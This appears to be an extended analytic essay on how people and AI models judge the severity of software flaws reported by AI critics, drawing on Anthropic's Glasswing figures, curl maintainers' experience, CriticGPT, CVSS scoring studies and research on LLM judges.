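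| Reviewers' verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real, and still high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| Real, but less severe | 493 | 28.1% |
| Not real | 165 | 9.4% |

The reviewers lowered the model's high or critical rating for 31% of the real flaws and kept it for the other 69%. The 493 overrated flaws outnumbered the 165 false alarms by three to one. A judge who could establish only whether each flaw was real would have rejected the false alarms but accepted the overrated flaws at the severity the model gave them.

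This happened even though Anthropic had tried to remove minor flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow in which a final copy of the model reads each report and has to confirm that the bug is "real and interesting". This step is meant to filter out valid bugs that affect one user in a million in obscure situations.

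Carlini and colleagues had reported much better agreement in April. In 89% of 198 reports, expert contractors gave exactly the same severity rating as the model, and in 98% they were within one level. A flaw that drops out of the top two levels can't have kept its exact rating, so exact agreement in May was at most 69% among the real flaws, which is too far below 89% to be explained by chance.

### Why the later figures look better

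Anthropic's dashboard for the project gives another high figure. In the version that Anthropic (2026) published on 2 November, Claude and the outside firms agreed exactly on 88.0% of 1,868 findings and were within one level on 97.9%:

| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
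| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

Claude rated 1,430 of these flaws high or critical, and the firms kept 1,373 of them at those levels. That is 96%, compared with 69% of the real flaws in May.

Better models may account for some of the difference, but the main reason is probably which findings the table includes. It covers only findings on Anthropic's disclosure ledger, a list of flaws that the company has reported to maintainers or plans to report. Anthropic prioritizes reporting high and critical flaws, so a flaw that a firm lowers to medium is less likely to appear in the table.

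By May, reviewers had lowered the severity ratings of 493 real flaws from high or critical to something less, but the November table contains only 57 such cases. Unless the firms later raised hundreds of their ratings, most of the 493 are missing from the table. The table also covers fewer than a third of the 6,009 findings that the firms had confirmed as real by November.

Something similar may have happened in April, since its figures of 89% and 98% are almost the same as November's. Carlini and colleagues don't explain how the 198 reports were selected, except to say that the most severe bugs went to the reviewers.

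Even in this favourable table, the firms agreed with only 170 of Claude's 302 "critical" ratings (56%) and moved most of the rest down to high. Overall, Claude rated 169 flaws too high and 56 too low by the firms' standards. Of those 56, Claude rated 38 medium or low that the firms rated high or critical, so a judge who ignored everything below high would have missed them.

The dashboard's most prominent figure is a "true positive rate" of 94.2%, the share of 6,376 reviewed findings that the firms confirmed as real. Anthropic counts a flaw as a true positive even if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, for instance because the affected code isn't normally reachable. It also counts real flaws that someone else had already reported. This definition is sensible for measuring whether the model invents bugs, but a critic that found only trivial flaws could score 100%. Anthropic calls the rate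 only one proxy for impact and considers the number of patches more reliable, though slow to accumulate. By November it knew of patches for 629 of the 5,087 flaws it had reported.

VulnCheck, which sells data about vulnerabilities, questions in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) how the rate could rise while Anthropic marked 1,654 findings as duplicates and withdrew 419. This partly confuses the two questions, because a duplicate of a real flaw is still real, even if it isn't worth reporting twice. KIberblick, a German site that runs its own AI search for bugs, makes a better criticism in *Glasswing* (2026), which is that the firms have reviewed only about 17% of the 37,966 findings, so the 94.2% doesn't cover the rest.

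### Overrating without exaggeration

A critic with no tendency to exaggerate could produce the May figures, because minor flaws are more common than severe ones. The figures therefore don't establish that the model exaggerates.

Suppose there are 1,000 real flaws, of which 200 deserve a high rating and 800 don't. The critic misjudges 10% of each group. It rates 180 of the 200 severe flaws high, along with 80 of the 800 lesser ones. The share of its high ratings that are correct is

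$$\frac{180}{180 + 80} \approx 69\%$$

This matches the May result, and the example also comes close on another count: this critic rates 26% of flaws high, and Mythos Preview rated 27% of its candidates high or critical. (The example's numbers are picked to fit, so they show only that the explanation is possible.)

One can tell the explanations apart by looking at the flaws that the critic rated low. The critic in the example underrates 20 of 740, or about 3%. If it had a habit of exaggerating, it would underrate hardly any. Anthropic's May update gives no such figure, because the reviewers were checking the findings with high ratings. In the November table, the firms raised 9% of Claude's medium and low ratings to high or critical. This is evidence against a simple habit of exaggeration, but the ledger over-represents severe flaws, which inflates that share.

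When a judge reads a list of flaws rated high, 31% of the real ones are overrated, whether the critic exaggerates or makes random errors. The remedy depends on which it is. If the critic exaggerates, the judge can mark all its ratings down. If its errors are random, doing so would lower the ratings of the 80 lesser flaws but also underrate many of the 180 severe ones, so the critic needs better information about each flaw instead.

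There is some evidence of random error in severity ratings. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview*, a security company's account of its own tests, reports that the same prompt produced different severity rankings on different runs.

### Where a bug becomes a vulnerability

In May 2026, the lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl received a report that someone had produced by running Mythos Preview on curl's code. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, writes that the report listed five "confirmed" security vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one and rated its severity low. Another was an ordinary bug. The other three described limitations that curl's documentation already mentions, and the team counted them as false alarms.

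The same report described about twenty bugs that it did not call vulnerabilities, and hardly any of those were false alarms. The model was good at finding mistakes in the code but worse at deciding which ones were security problems.

Five findings are too few to support a rate, but a bigger batch arrived in November. curl had joined an Anthropic service that sends maintainers the model's reports without human review. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes the service as an optional fast track. Anthropic set it up because people couldn't review findings as fast as the model produced them. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that Anthropic's models had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and people had reviewed only about 6,000.

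The first email to curl listed 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's initial verdicts:

- 5 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- 36 were "just bugs".
- 3 weren't bugs at all.
- 1 was completely wrong. It had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified something that needed fixing, but only 5 of those 41 (12%) were vulnerabilities. The other 36, or 80% of all the reports, were just bugs. Stenberg concludes that the reports were high quality but "way too eager" to call things vulnerabilities. Earlier in the year, about 43% of the vulnerability reports that curl received were just bugs. Many of those earlier reports also involved AI, so the difference doesn't show how AI compares with people. Stenberg says that human reporters also have trouble telling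 bugs from vulnerabilities.

Many AI-written reports to curl involve strange sequences of calls or combinations of options that no real application is likely to use. Users normally report a bug because they ran into it, so a user's report is some evidence that the bug happens in practice. An AI critic's report doesn't provide that evidence, even when it includes a program that triggers the bug every time. Stenberg says AI-written reports now often include good programs of this kind. Writing one used to be among the hardest parts of reporting a bug, so it showed that someone thought the problem was worth a lot of work, but it now takes "a prompt or two".

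The exaggeration in the November batch was mostly small. The scanner rated 44 of the 45 findings low severity and the other one medium. For most of the 36 overstated findings, the disagreement was only between low severity and none. curl's maintainers had also raised their requirements for a low rating and now dismiss more issues as too unlikely to matter, so some of the 36 might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier.

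The step still has practical consequences. If the curl team accepts a flaw as a vulnerability, however minor, it registers the flaw in the public catalogue and writes an advisory, and security teams around the world then have to decide whether to update their software. If the flaw is just a bug, someone only has to fix it.

The low acceptance rate is also a poor measure of the scanner's best work. In September, before curl joined the service, Luna Tong at Anthropic had used the scanner to find one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl in a long time. A malicious server could interrupt an upload in a way that left curl using memory it had already released. The server could then fill that memory with data that made curl run the attacker's code. curl's team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. It was only the third flaw the team had rated high severity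 since 2021.

Even then, the team thought a successful attack would be extremely difficult. The attacker would need an upload of roughly the right size and a particular pattern of memory use that differs between systems, and the most likely result was a crash. The team therefore rated the flaw high rather than critical. A maintainer who had stopped reading the scanner's reports because most were trivial would have missed this one.

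### Are maintainers' ratings the right standard?

The share of real flaws that reviewers considered important varies enormously:

| Findings reviewed | Real | Real and important | Important, as a share of real | What "important" means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python packages, sample of 50 | 56% | 32% | 57% | Worth reporting |
| Python packages, top-scored 21 | 86% | 81% | 94% | Worth reporting |
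| Glasswing, May, 1,752 | 90.6% | 62.4% | 69% | Still high or critical |
| curl, November, 45 | 91% | 11% | 12% | A vulnerability at all |

Glasswing and curl have almost the same share of real flaws. The gap between 69% and 12% comes partly from the different questions, since a flaw first rated low can be downgraded in only one way. The reviewers also differed, as Anthropic hired the firms that reviewed the Glasswing findings, while curl's maintainers judged reports about their own software.

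There is one direct comparison between Claude's severity ratings and those of maintainers. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an analysis for VulnCheck, covers findings on Anthropic's ledger that both had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and maintainers rated 51.3% high or critical. Of the findings Claude rated high or critical, maintainers therefore also rated between 47% and 56% high or critical. The share is 56% if they raised none of Claude's lower ratings to that range, and 47% if they raised all of them.

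Garrity doesn't say how many findings this covers. Anthropic chose mostly severe flaws to report, so the 91.5% is not in itself a sign of exaggeration. But the comparison may make Claude's ratings look more accurate than they are. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), maintainers typically give their rating in a published security advisory. A maintainer who decides that a finding is just a bug has no reason to publish one, so cases like curl's 36 would mostly be missing from the comparison.

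Anthropic attributes the gap to project-specific rules that maintainers apply and that Claude doesn't have when it rates a flaw. The same flaw could be critical for one project and low for another. This explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't check it. Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, complains that the ledger gives ratings without the assumptions behind them, so nobody can tell whether Claude and a maintainer disagreed about the likelihood of an attack or the damage.

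Maintainers know their software better than anyone, but they also have reasons to rate flaws low. Every vulnerability they accept means more work for a small team. Stenberg describes curl's maintainers as overloaded and calls their recent changes a survival strategy. They stopped taking vulnerability reports for all of July, and he says he aims to reject more reports of flaws that don't hurt actual users.

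People who find flaws have an incentive to overstate their severity, because a severe vulnerability brings more credit than a bug. For an AI company, it also advertises the model. Stenberg considers it "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem. His team could quickly tell that more than 90% of the reports it received over the last few years were less than high severity.

Neither side can rate a bug's severity however it likes. Some of curl's developers sell support to companies that expect secure software, and a reporter who thinks the project has wrongly refused to register a vulnerability can appeal. One reporter appealed in February 2026 over a bug in how curl checked a website's certificate. The bug put users at risk only if they connected to an address that began with a dot, which the internet's normal naming system doesn't allow. curl's developers had fixed it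 two months earlier but thought it too unlikely to count as a vulnerability. MITRE, which decided the appeal, agreed with them in June. This is only one case, but it shows that an outside reviewer can agree with a maintainer's low rating.

Anthropic's policy is generally to defer to the maintainer when they disagree about a flaw's severity, with exceptions such as credible evidence that someone is already exploiting it. Attacks would be a useful measure of severity because they don't depend on anyone's rating. VulnCheck counted 442 registered vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had used two. But Anthropic reports flaws so that maintainers can fix them before attackers use them. The low count could therefore mean that the flaws were minor or that the fixes came in time.

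Maintainers can also lack the most relevant facts. Stenberg says his team doesn't know how people use curl, so it rates each flaw from the project's point of view and expects some affected users to rate it differently. That is a reasonable way to decide whether curl should publish an advisory, but a company that relies on one of those strange combinations of options would need to make its own assessment.

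## How well do people and models judge the severity of a flaw they did not find?

A company that wants to know whether a curl flaw affects it has to judge a problem that somebody else found and described. People who read AI critiques usually have to do the same. OpenAI collected many such judgments when it trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that criticised short pieces of code.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024), contractors edited subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had just caught it in review. They then compared four critiques of the same code without knowing who or what had written them. They rated, from 1 to 7, whether each critique caught the known bug, missed any severe problem, included a nitpick, or included an invented problem. They also rated its concision and overall quality. OpenAI trained its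 critic model to earn high overall ratings, so the contractors' sense of what was too minor to mention shaped what the model learned to report.

The contractors agreed more about whether a critique had caught the known bug than about whether it contained a nitpick. When they had no description of a known bug, they often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. People judging critiques of real work normally have no such description, because nobody has planted a bug and described it for them.

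McAleese and colleagues also found that critiques listing more problems caught more bugs but contained more nitpicks and invented problems. They could adjust the balance by generating 28 critiques of each piece of code and keeping the one with the highest value of

$$r + \lambda h$$

where r is a model's prediction of the contractors' rating, h is the number of passages the critique comments on, and λ is a bonus for length. They don't know which value of λ is best. It depends on how much a missed bug costs compared with a false one, which is itself a question about severity.

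Contractors who wrote critiques with CriticGPT's help often deleted its comments and less often added their own. Their critiques were more comprehensive than those of unassisted contractors, and contained fewer nitpicks and invented problems than CriticGPT's own. On real ChatGPT bugs, other contractors preferred the assisted critiques to the unassisted ones 60% of the time, and preferred CriticGPT's unedited critiques to the unassisted ones 63% of the time. The contractors' edits therefore made CriticGPT's critiques more accurate, but did not make other contractors prefer them more often.

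CriticGPT sometimes overstated severity. In one example, ChatGPT wrote a function that was supposed to open only files inside a folder called `/safedir`. The function checked only how the path began, so it would also open files in a folder called `/safedir_private`. CriticGPT correctly flagged this security hole, but in the same critique it also flagged opening the file in read mode as a possible source of vulnerabilities, which is far-fetched.

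OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) announced plans to use AI critics to help people rate ChatGPT's answers. Critics have since moved from reviewing code snippets to reviewing whole projects, and the person reading a critique may now have to rate the severity of a vulnerability in software they have never seen.

### How a CVSS score works

Judges of security flaws have a shared scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which Google and Red Hat used when they disagreed about the FFmpeg flaw. FIRST, a US non-profit that supports computer security teams, maintains it. Under the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document*, a rater answers eight questions about a flaw, and a fixed formula turns the answers into a base score between 0 and 10.

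| Metric | What the rater decides | Answers and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Where the attacker has to be | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker can't control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
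| User interaction (UI) | Whether someone else has to do something | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Confidentiality (C), integrity (I), availability (A) | How badly the attack exposes data, alters data or stops the system working | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |
| Scope | Whether the damage crosses a security boundary | Unchanged or changed |

Scope has no weight of its own. It selects between two versions of the formula, and a changed scope gives a higher score. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, a page of the US government's National Vulnerability Database, gives both versions. If scope is unchanged and there is some impact, the formula is

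$$\text{ISS} = 1 - (1-C)(1-I)(1-A)$$

$$\text{score} = \text{roundup}\big(\min(6.42 \times \text{ISS} + 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI,\ 10)\big)$$

where ISS is the impact sub-score and the result is rounded up to one decimal place. Scores up to 3.9 are low, those from 4.0 to 6.9 medium, those from 7.0 to 8.9 high, and anything above that critical.

Suppose a website lets users change the e-mail address on their account without entering their password again. One rater imagines an attacker who sits down at a computer that the owner has left logged in. The attack vector is physical, the complexity is low, and the attacker needs no privileges and no help. The rater thinks the attacker can see and change a little personal data, so confidentiality and integrity are low and availability is none. The impact sub-score is 1 − 0.78 × 0.78 = 0.3916, and the score is

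$$6.42 \times 0.3916 + 8.22 \times 0.2 \times 0.77 \times 0.85 \times 0.85 \approx 2.51 + 0.91 = 3.42$$

which rounds up to 3.5. A second rater points out that the attacker can now request a password reset, receive it at the new address and take over the account. A third agrees, and imagines an attacker who has hijacked the user's login over the internet.

| Rater | Attacker's position | Damage | Calculation | Score |
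|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | At an unlocked computer | Limited | 2.51 + 0.91 | 3.5 (low) |
| Second | At an unlocked computer | Account takeover | 5.18 + 0.91 | 6.1 (medium) |
| Third | Online, with a hijacked login | Account takeover | 5.18 + 2.84 | 8.1 (high) |

All three raters did the arithmetic correctly. They disagree because they made different assumptions about the attack, which the formula can't check.

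The formula also reflects opinions about how much each answer should count. NIST's *Measuring the CVSS Base Score Equation*, a draft from the US standards institute, compared the formula's scores with those from the nearest scoring system that fully matched the recorded opinions of CVSS's maintainers. The two sets of scores differed by only 0.13 points on average. The formula therefore represents its maintainers' views well, but this doesn't show that their views are right.

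### People disagree with each other and with themselves

*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 people who rate flaws with CVSS and had an average of 6.5 years' experience doing so. Each rated four flaws from short written descriptions. The study compared some of their answers with FIRST's official guidance.

| Flaw | Official answer | Share who gave it |
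|---|---|---|
| A malicious web page attacks the Chrome browser | Network attack | About 70% |
| A malicious PDF attacks Adobe Acrobat | Local attack | About 60% |
| A victim clicks a link that runs malicious code on a website | User interaction required | 76% |
| A website contains malicious code that runs for every visitor | User interaction required | 58% |

Scope gave the worst results. On each of five flaws, about 60% of raters said it was unchanged and 40% said changed. The official answer was "unchanged" for three of the flaws and "changed" for the other two, so the raters' answers had almost nothing to do with the flaw. One participant wrote that if you ask ten people, "you get 10 coin tosses". CVSS 4.0 dropped the question, and according to Sophos' *Prioritizing patching*, raters now rate the impact on the vulnerable system separately from the impact on other systems the attack reaches.

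Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of their flaws again, and 68% of them changed the severity level of at least one. Of the 118 individual ratings, 51 changed (43%), with 27 going up and 24 going down. This looks like noise, with little tendency to exaggerate or play down severity. Averaging several people's ratings would reduce this noise, but it wouldn't correct a mistake that most of them share, like the one about scope.

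These figures may overstate how much raters usually disagree, because Wunder and colleagues chose flaws and questions that experienced raters had described as contentious. An earlier study by Holm and Afridi, which they summarise, used fixed and randomly selected flaws and still found that 38% of ratings differed from NVD's in severity level.

Some raters also started from the score they wanted. One participant chose "physical" as the attack vector for a minor weakness to force a low score. A precise CVSS score can therefore reflect a rater's gut feeling.

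There is less evidence about ordinary bugs, which don't have CVSS scores. The two researchers who reviewed AI-written reports about Python packages had low agreement, with a kappa of 0.31.

### Eight models and 240 bug reports

If people are this inconsistent, a company with more reports than it can read might have a model rate the flaws instead. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models on 240 reports from Huntr, a platform where outside researchers report security flaws for a reward. The software's vendor and the researcher had agreed on a CVSS rating for each flaw. The models read the full reports, including the researcher's own account of what an attacker could do.

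Feng and colleagues asked models for a score in four ways: plainly, with an instruction to reason step by step, with a worked example, and with both. They used only two of these prompts on DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step anyway. Of the 30 combinations of model and prompt, the best two, one with GPT-4o and one with Llama 3.1 405B, each gave the agreed severity level for 49.58% of the reports. Always answering "medium" would have been right for 39.17%. Further training on other reports raised a small model to 56.25%, but this figure is probably too high because the researchers had picked the training settings using the same 240 reports they tested it on.

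Most errors were overestimates. Every combination overrated at least 45.4% of the reports, and one overrated 91.0%, counting any overestimate, even by a tenth of a point. But one combination underrated 47.9% of the reports and so overrated at most 52.1%, which means its errors must have been nearly balanced. Between 5.0% and 41.6% of predictions were off by two or more severity levels, such as rating a low flaw high.

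When the prompt contained a worked example without step-by-step reasoning, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity reports in the sample. A judge who always answered "medium" would miss all 25, so this result alone doesn't show that the models exaggerate severity. But seven of the eight models also chose "high" more often than it appeared in the agreed ratings, which is better evidence of an upward bias. Feng and colleagues attribute the bias to an asymmetry between high and low ratings, since a report rarely contains the evidence needed for a low one.

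Some mistakes were just bad arithmetic. For a flaw whose correct score was the maximum, 10.0, two models chose the right inputs but answered 9.8, the correct score for the same flaw with its scope unchanged. A program that applies the formula to the model's inputs would prevent these errors.

### Three ways to overrate a flaw

To find out why the models chose the wrong inputs, Feng and colleagues compared the models' reasoning with the agreed ratings for four reports and identified three confusions.

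The models treated potential damage as if it had been shown. One flaw let an attacker overwrite files on a server, and according to the report, the attacker could use this to plant a login key. The agreed rating for confidentiality was "none", because overwriting a file doesn't reveal any data. Every model that gave a usable answer rated it "high", and DeepSeek-R1's reasoning went from overwriting files to running code to reading secrets.

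The models also confused the size of the damage with crossing a security boundary. In an example from the CVSS specification, a flaw in Microsoft Word lets an attacker compromise all the system files on a computer. Scope is unchanged because the same authority controls access for both Word and the files, but all eight models said that scope had changed.

Finally, when a report left out information, the models assumed the most severe case. For example, a report about a flaw in a software library may not state whether attackers can reach the flaw over the internet, because that depends on the programs that use the library. The models' output often noted that information was missing but still gave a higher rating.

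The third confusion isn't always a mistake. FIRST tells raters to assume the "reasonable worst case" across the places where people run the software, but also to keep to outcomes they are confident an attacker can achieve. A rater who assumes that some program exposes the library to the internet is following the first instruction. The three confusions come from only four reports and the Word example, so nobody knows how many of the errors each one accounts for.

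### Was the frontier model wrong?

Most of these models are old. The newest of the eight, DeepSeek-R1, came out in January 2025. Feng and colleagues tested a current frontier model, Claude Opus 5.5, on only four of the 240 reports, giving it a tool for running code and a copy of the CVSS specification. It calculated every score correctly. A current frontier model also answered the Word question correctly, though it might have remembered the answer from the specification.

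One of the four reports described a website that let users change their email address without a password, as in the worked example above. Opus 5.5 reasoned that an attacker could reset the password and take over the account, and gave a score of 6.1. Feng and colleagues count this as the first confusion, because the reporter never claimed a takeover was possible.

They then had a model rewrite the report with separate headings for what the attacker gains, what the demonstration showed, what the reporter claims and what remains unknown. Opus 5.5 scored this version 4.2 (medium). It had given 2.4 (low) to an earlier rewrite, which stated that the reporter claimed no takeover. Both versions described the same flaw, so the difference in wording was enough to change its severity rating.

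The model's first answer wasn't obviously wrong. NVD had scored this flaw 3.5 and Huntr had scored it 8.1, which match the scores of the first and third raters in the worked example, although other inputs could produce the same totals. On many websites, someone who controls an account's e-mail address controls the account. Whether that is true here depends on where the site sends password resets, which someone could test. The reporter didn't mention a takeover, which is weak evidence that one wouldn't work.

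The two published scores differed for three of the four reports, which makes the 49.58% hard to interpret. Some of the models' errors may be defensible disagreements with a single label, and nobody has measured how often independent experts would agree on these reports. Newer Claude models came much closer to the outside firms' ratings in Project Glasswing, but those ratings covered a selected set of findings.

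### Seeing a flaw without giving it enough weight

A judge can also see a serious flaw and still reach the wrong decision. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tests this with experiments from 981 prominent machine-learning papers. For each experiment, a model wrote a proposal of about 1,000 words and then a second version with one serious flaw. In the most common type of flaw, something else changes along with the thing being tested. For example, a new training method might be tested on a larger model than the old method, so nobody could tell whether the method or the model's size had improved the results. The median edit changed only 2% of the text.

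Ebadian and colleagues asked language models to choose the sounder of the two proposals in each of 1,858 pairs. They showed each pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the original proposal both times. Random guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Claude Fable 5 declined to answer about 8% of the pairs and scored 79.6% on the rest.

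The order in which the two proposals appeared strongly affected some models' choices. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the original in 66% of individual comparisons, but in both orders for only 43% of pairs. When it was right in only one order, its reasoning for the correct answer identified the planted flaw 92% of the time, yet it preferred the flawed proposal when the two were swapped.

That check covered only the correct answers, so it doesn't show whether the model noticed the flaw when it chose wrongly. But when Ebadian and colleagues read the reasoning behind wrong answers, they found that models often mentioned the flaw. Some dismissed it as standard practice or accepted the proposal's own justification. Others criticised both proposals and failed to work out which criticism was decisive.

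A critique can help with this. On 896 of the harder pairs, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when told that one proposal was flawed, and better still when also told the type of flaw. Reviews that sorted the problems in both proposals into critical, notable and minor also helped, even without any hint that one proposal had been altered.

All of these judges could compare the flawed proposal with a nearly identical sound version, which judges of real work usually can't do. Every model became less accurate when it scored each proposal separately from 0 to 100, which Ebadian and colleagues consider closer to how people would use such a judge in practice. Opus 5 gave the original the higher score in only 68.8% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

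They also asked people with graduate-level training in machine learning to review 210 pairs. Before learning which version had the planted flaw, the reviewers preferred the original in 59% of cases and the flawed version in 35%, and were undecided in the rest. The researchers had deliberately included many pairs that the best models got wrong, so these figures aren't a fair measure of human ability.

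The next step is more relevant to critiques because the researchers revealed the flaw and the reviewers decided whether it was real and serious enough to make the original clearly better. Of the 73 reviewers who had preferred the flawed version, 46 now agreed that the flaw was real and that serious. An explanation can evidently change a trained person's mind about how much a flaw matters, although some of the 46 may have deferred to what the researchers presented as the right answer.

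When reviewers didn't accept a flaw, they mostly agreed that the edit had changed the experiment, but not that it had clearly made it worse. They saw the edit as a legitimate alternative, or thought its seriousness depended on assumptions the proposal didn't state. Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of all pairs contain a real and serious flaw. Some of the models' "errors" are therefore disputes about severity in which the model may be right.

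### When a longer explanation leads to more rejections

A judge's decision also depends on how much doubt the judge needs before rejecting the work. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied how this threshold is affected when the policy explains how it checked its own work.

Five models judged an assistant's restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks. The person asking had several requirements, such as good food and a low price, and the recommendation either met them all or broke exactly one. When a recommendation broke a requirement, the judge always saw a customer review that exposed the error. The assistant's account of its recommendation ranged from nothing to eight steps, and in one of the eight it claimed to have double-checked the requirement that a bad recommendation broke.

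One might expect the longer accounts to make the judges too trusting. In fact they caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations on average, whatever the account claimed. But some of them rejected far more good ones:

| Judge | False alarms with no account | False alarms with the longest account |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% |
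| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 58% | 96% |

Chen and colleagues analyse this with signal detection theory, which separates a judge's ability to tell good work from bad from the judge's readiness to reject. If H is the share of bad work that the judge rejects and F is the share of good work that it rejects, the two quantities are

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad \text{and} \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

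where z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. A higher d′ means a better ability to tell them apart, and a lower c means a greater readiness to reject. Between no account and the longest one, d′ went from 2.42 to 2.68 and c fell from −0.94 to −1.58. Overall accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, which could easily look like a loss of ability.

The estimates of d′ are imprecise because the judges caught almost every bad recommendation, and small differences in rates near 100% change d′ a lot. The tasks were probably too easy to show whether a persuasive account can hide a subtler error. The rise in false alarms is much clearer.

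About 60% of the false alarms in the table came from judges that couldn't tell which restaurant a review was about. When the researchers labelled the reviews, this complaint disappeared and false alarms fell sharply. False alarms still rose with longer accounts for the same three models, from 25% to 65% for Qwen3-Next. In roughly half of the remaining false alarms, the judge counted a requirement as unmet because no review confirmed that the restaurant met it. This resembles the third confusion in the CVSS study, where models treated missing information as a bad sign.

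Whether the extra suspicion is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. With unlabelled reviews, a detailed account cut the share of bad recommendations that the judges missed from 1.4% to zero, but raised the false alarm rate from 39% to 60%. If half of the recommendations are bad, the extra suspicion is worthwhile only when missing a bad recommendation does at least 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. The judges couldn't weigh these harms because they had to reject a recommendation for breaking any requirement, however little it mattered to the customer.

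### What expertise adds

Some severity judgments depend on knowledge of the field, such as how attackers take over accounts or why testing a system on its training data is misleading. Others depend on knowing how people use the work, which an expert in the field may not know at all.

Basic training in security helps. Wunder and colleagues describe a study by Allodi and colleagues in which computer science students rated flaws less accurately than security students and professionals did. Beyond that, experience seems to add less than one might expect. In Wunder and colleagues' own survey, people who had used CVSS for longer were no more accurate. Those who consulted the official documents during a rating did better, though they may also have been more careful people. The researchers measured accuracy by agreement with FIRST's guidance on three of the CVSS metrics, which tests whether raters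 know the rules. Experienced raters might still be better at predicting actual harm.

The survey avoided the questions that depend most on how people use the software. Even so, participants remarked 67 times that they lacked the context to rate a flaw's impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability. They made 20 such remarks about attack vector, user interaction and scope combined.

FIRST therefore divides the work between the organisation that maintains the software, which usually provides the base score, and the organisations that use it, which can adjust the score to their circumstances. FIRST gives the example of a service that normally runs with an administrator's powers but that one organisation runs with restricted ones. If anyone on the internet can take full control of the service, the base score is 9.8. If the restrictions reduce all three impacts from high to low, the organisation's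 own score is 7.3. Only 55% of survey respondents used such optional adjustments at work, although 70% wanted to be able to make them.

Even an adjusted score is incomplete because, as FIRST notes, CVSS doesn't cover financial losses, danger to life or the number of customers affected. For the flaw that lets someone change an e-mail address, a security expert can explain how the takeover would work, but the website's owner knows whether the accounts hold medical records or something less sensitive, such as saved recipes.

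An AI critic may know more about security than anyone who reads its report, so a judge's most useful contribution could be facts like these, which the judge can supply without understanding the code. But the owner has to realise which facts matter. Someone who doesn't understand the e-mail flaw would have no reason to mention that the site sends password resets to the new address.

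## Can severity itself be made checkable?

A critic could show a website's owner how serious the e-mail flaw is by taking over a test account. The critic would change the account's e-mail address without the password, request a password reset and log in. Even an owner who doesn't understand the flaw would be alarmed to see a stranger take over an account this way.

Judging severity may not always require an expert. A severity rating is a claim about what will happen if nobody fixes the flaw, how often, and to whom. A judge can ask for evidence of these consequences, just as they can ask for evidence of the flaw.

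### Demonstrating the harm

In Test C, the billing module charged a customer twice after a timeout. To show that this would happen in practice, the critic could build a copy of the whole billing system and connect it to the payment processor's own test service. It would then cut the connection in the middle of a charge and let the system run until it produced the customer's statement. If the statement showed two charges, the critic would know that the processor hadn't removed the duplicate and that no later step had cancelled it. Test C didn't rule out either correction.

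The judge still has to decide whether the copy is realistic. Suppose the copy waits 30 hours before retrying, which is long enough for the processor to discard the key, while the real system retries after ten seconds. The double charge does happen in the copy, but it doesn't show that the real system would charge twice. A program can list most of the differences by comparing the two systems' settings, but there may be hundreds, and someone has to recognize that the retry delay, unlike the server's name, affects whether the double charge occurs.

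A successful demonstration shows that a flaw can do at least the harm demonstrated, but a failed one shows much less, because the critic may have given up too early. Demanding demonstrations therefore protects a judge against overrated flaws better than against underrated ones. A rule that counted only demonstrated harm would be dangerous because it could underrate flaws like the serious but hard-to-exploit one in curl's uploads.

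### Sampling from real use

A demonstration doesn't show how often the harm would happen. For that, the critic can run the program on a random sample of inputs from normal use and report the failure rate. If n random inputs produce no failures, the judge can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n, because

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

for a small failure rate p. It takes about 3,000 clean invoices to show that a program misreads fewer than one in a thousand.

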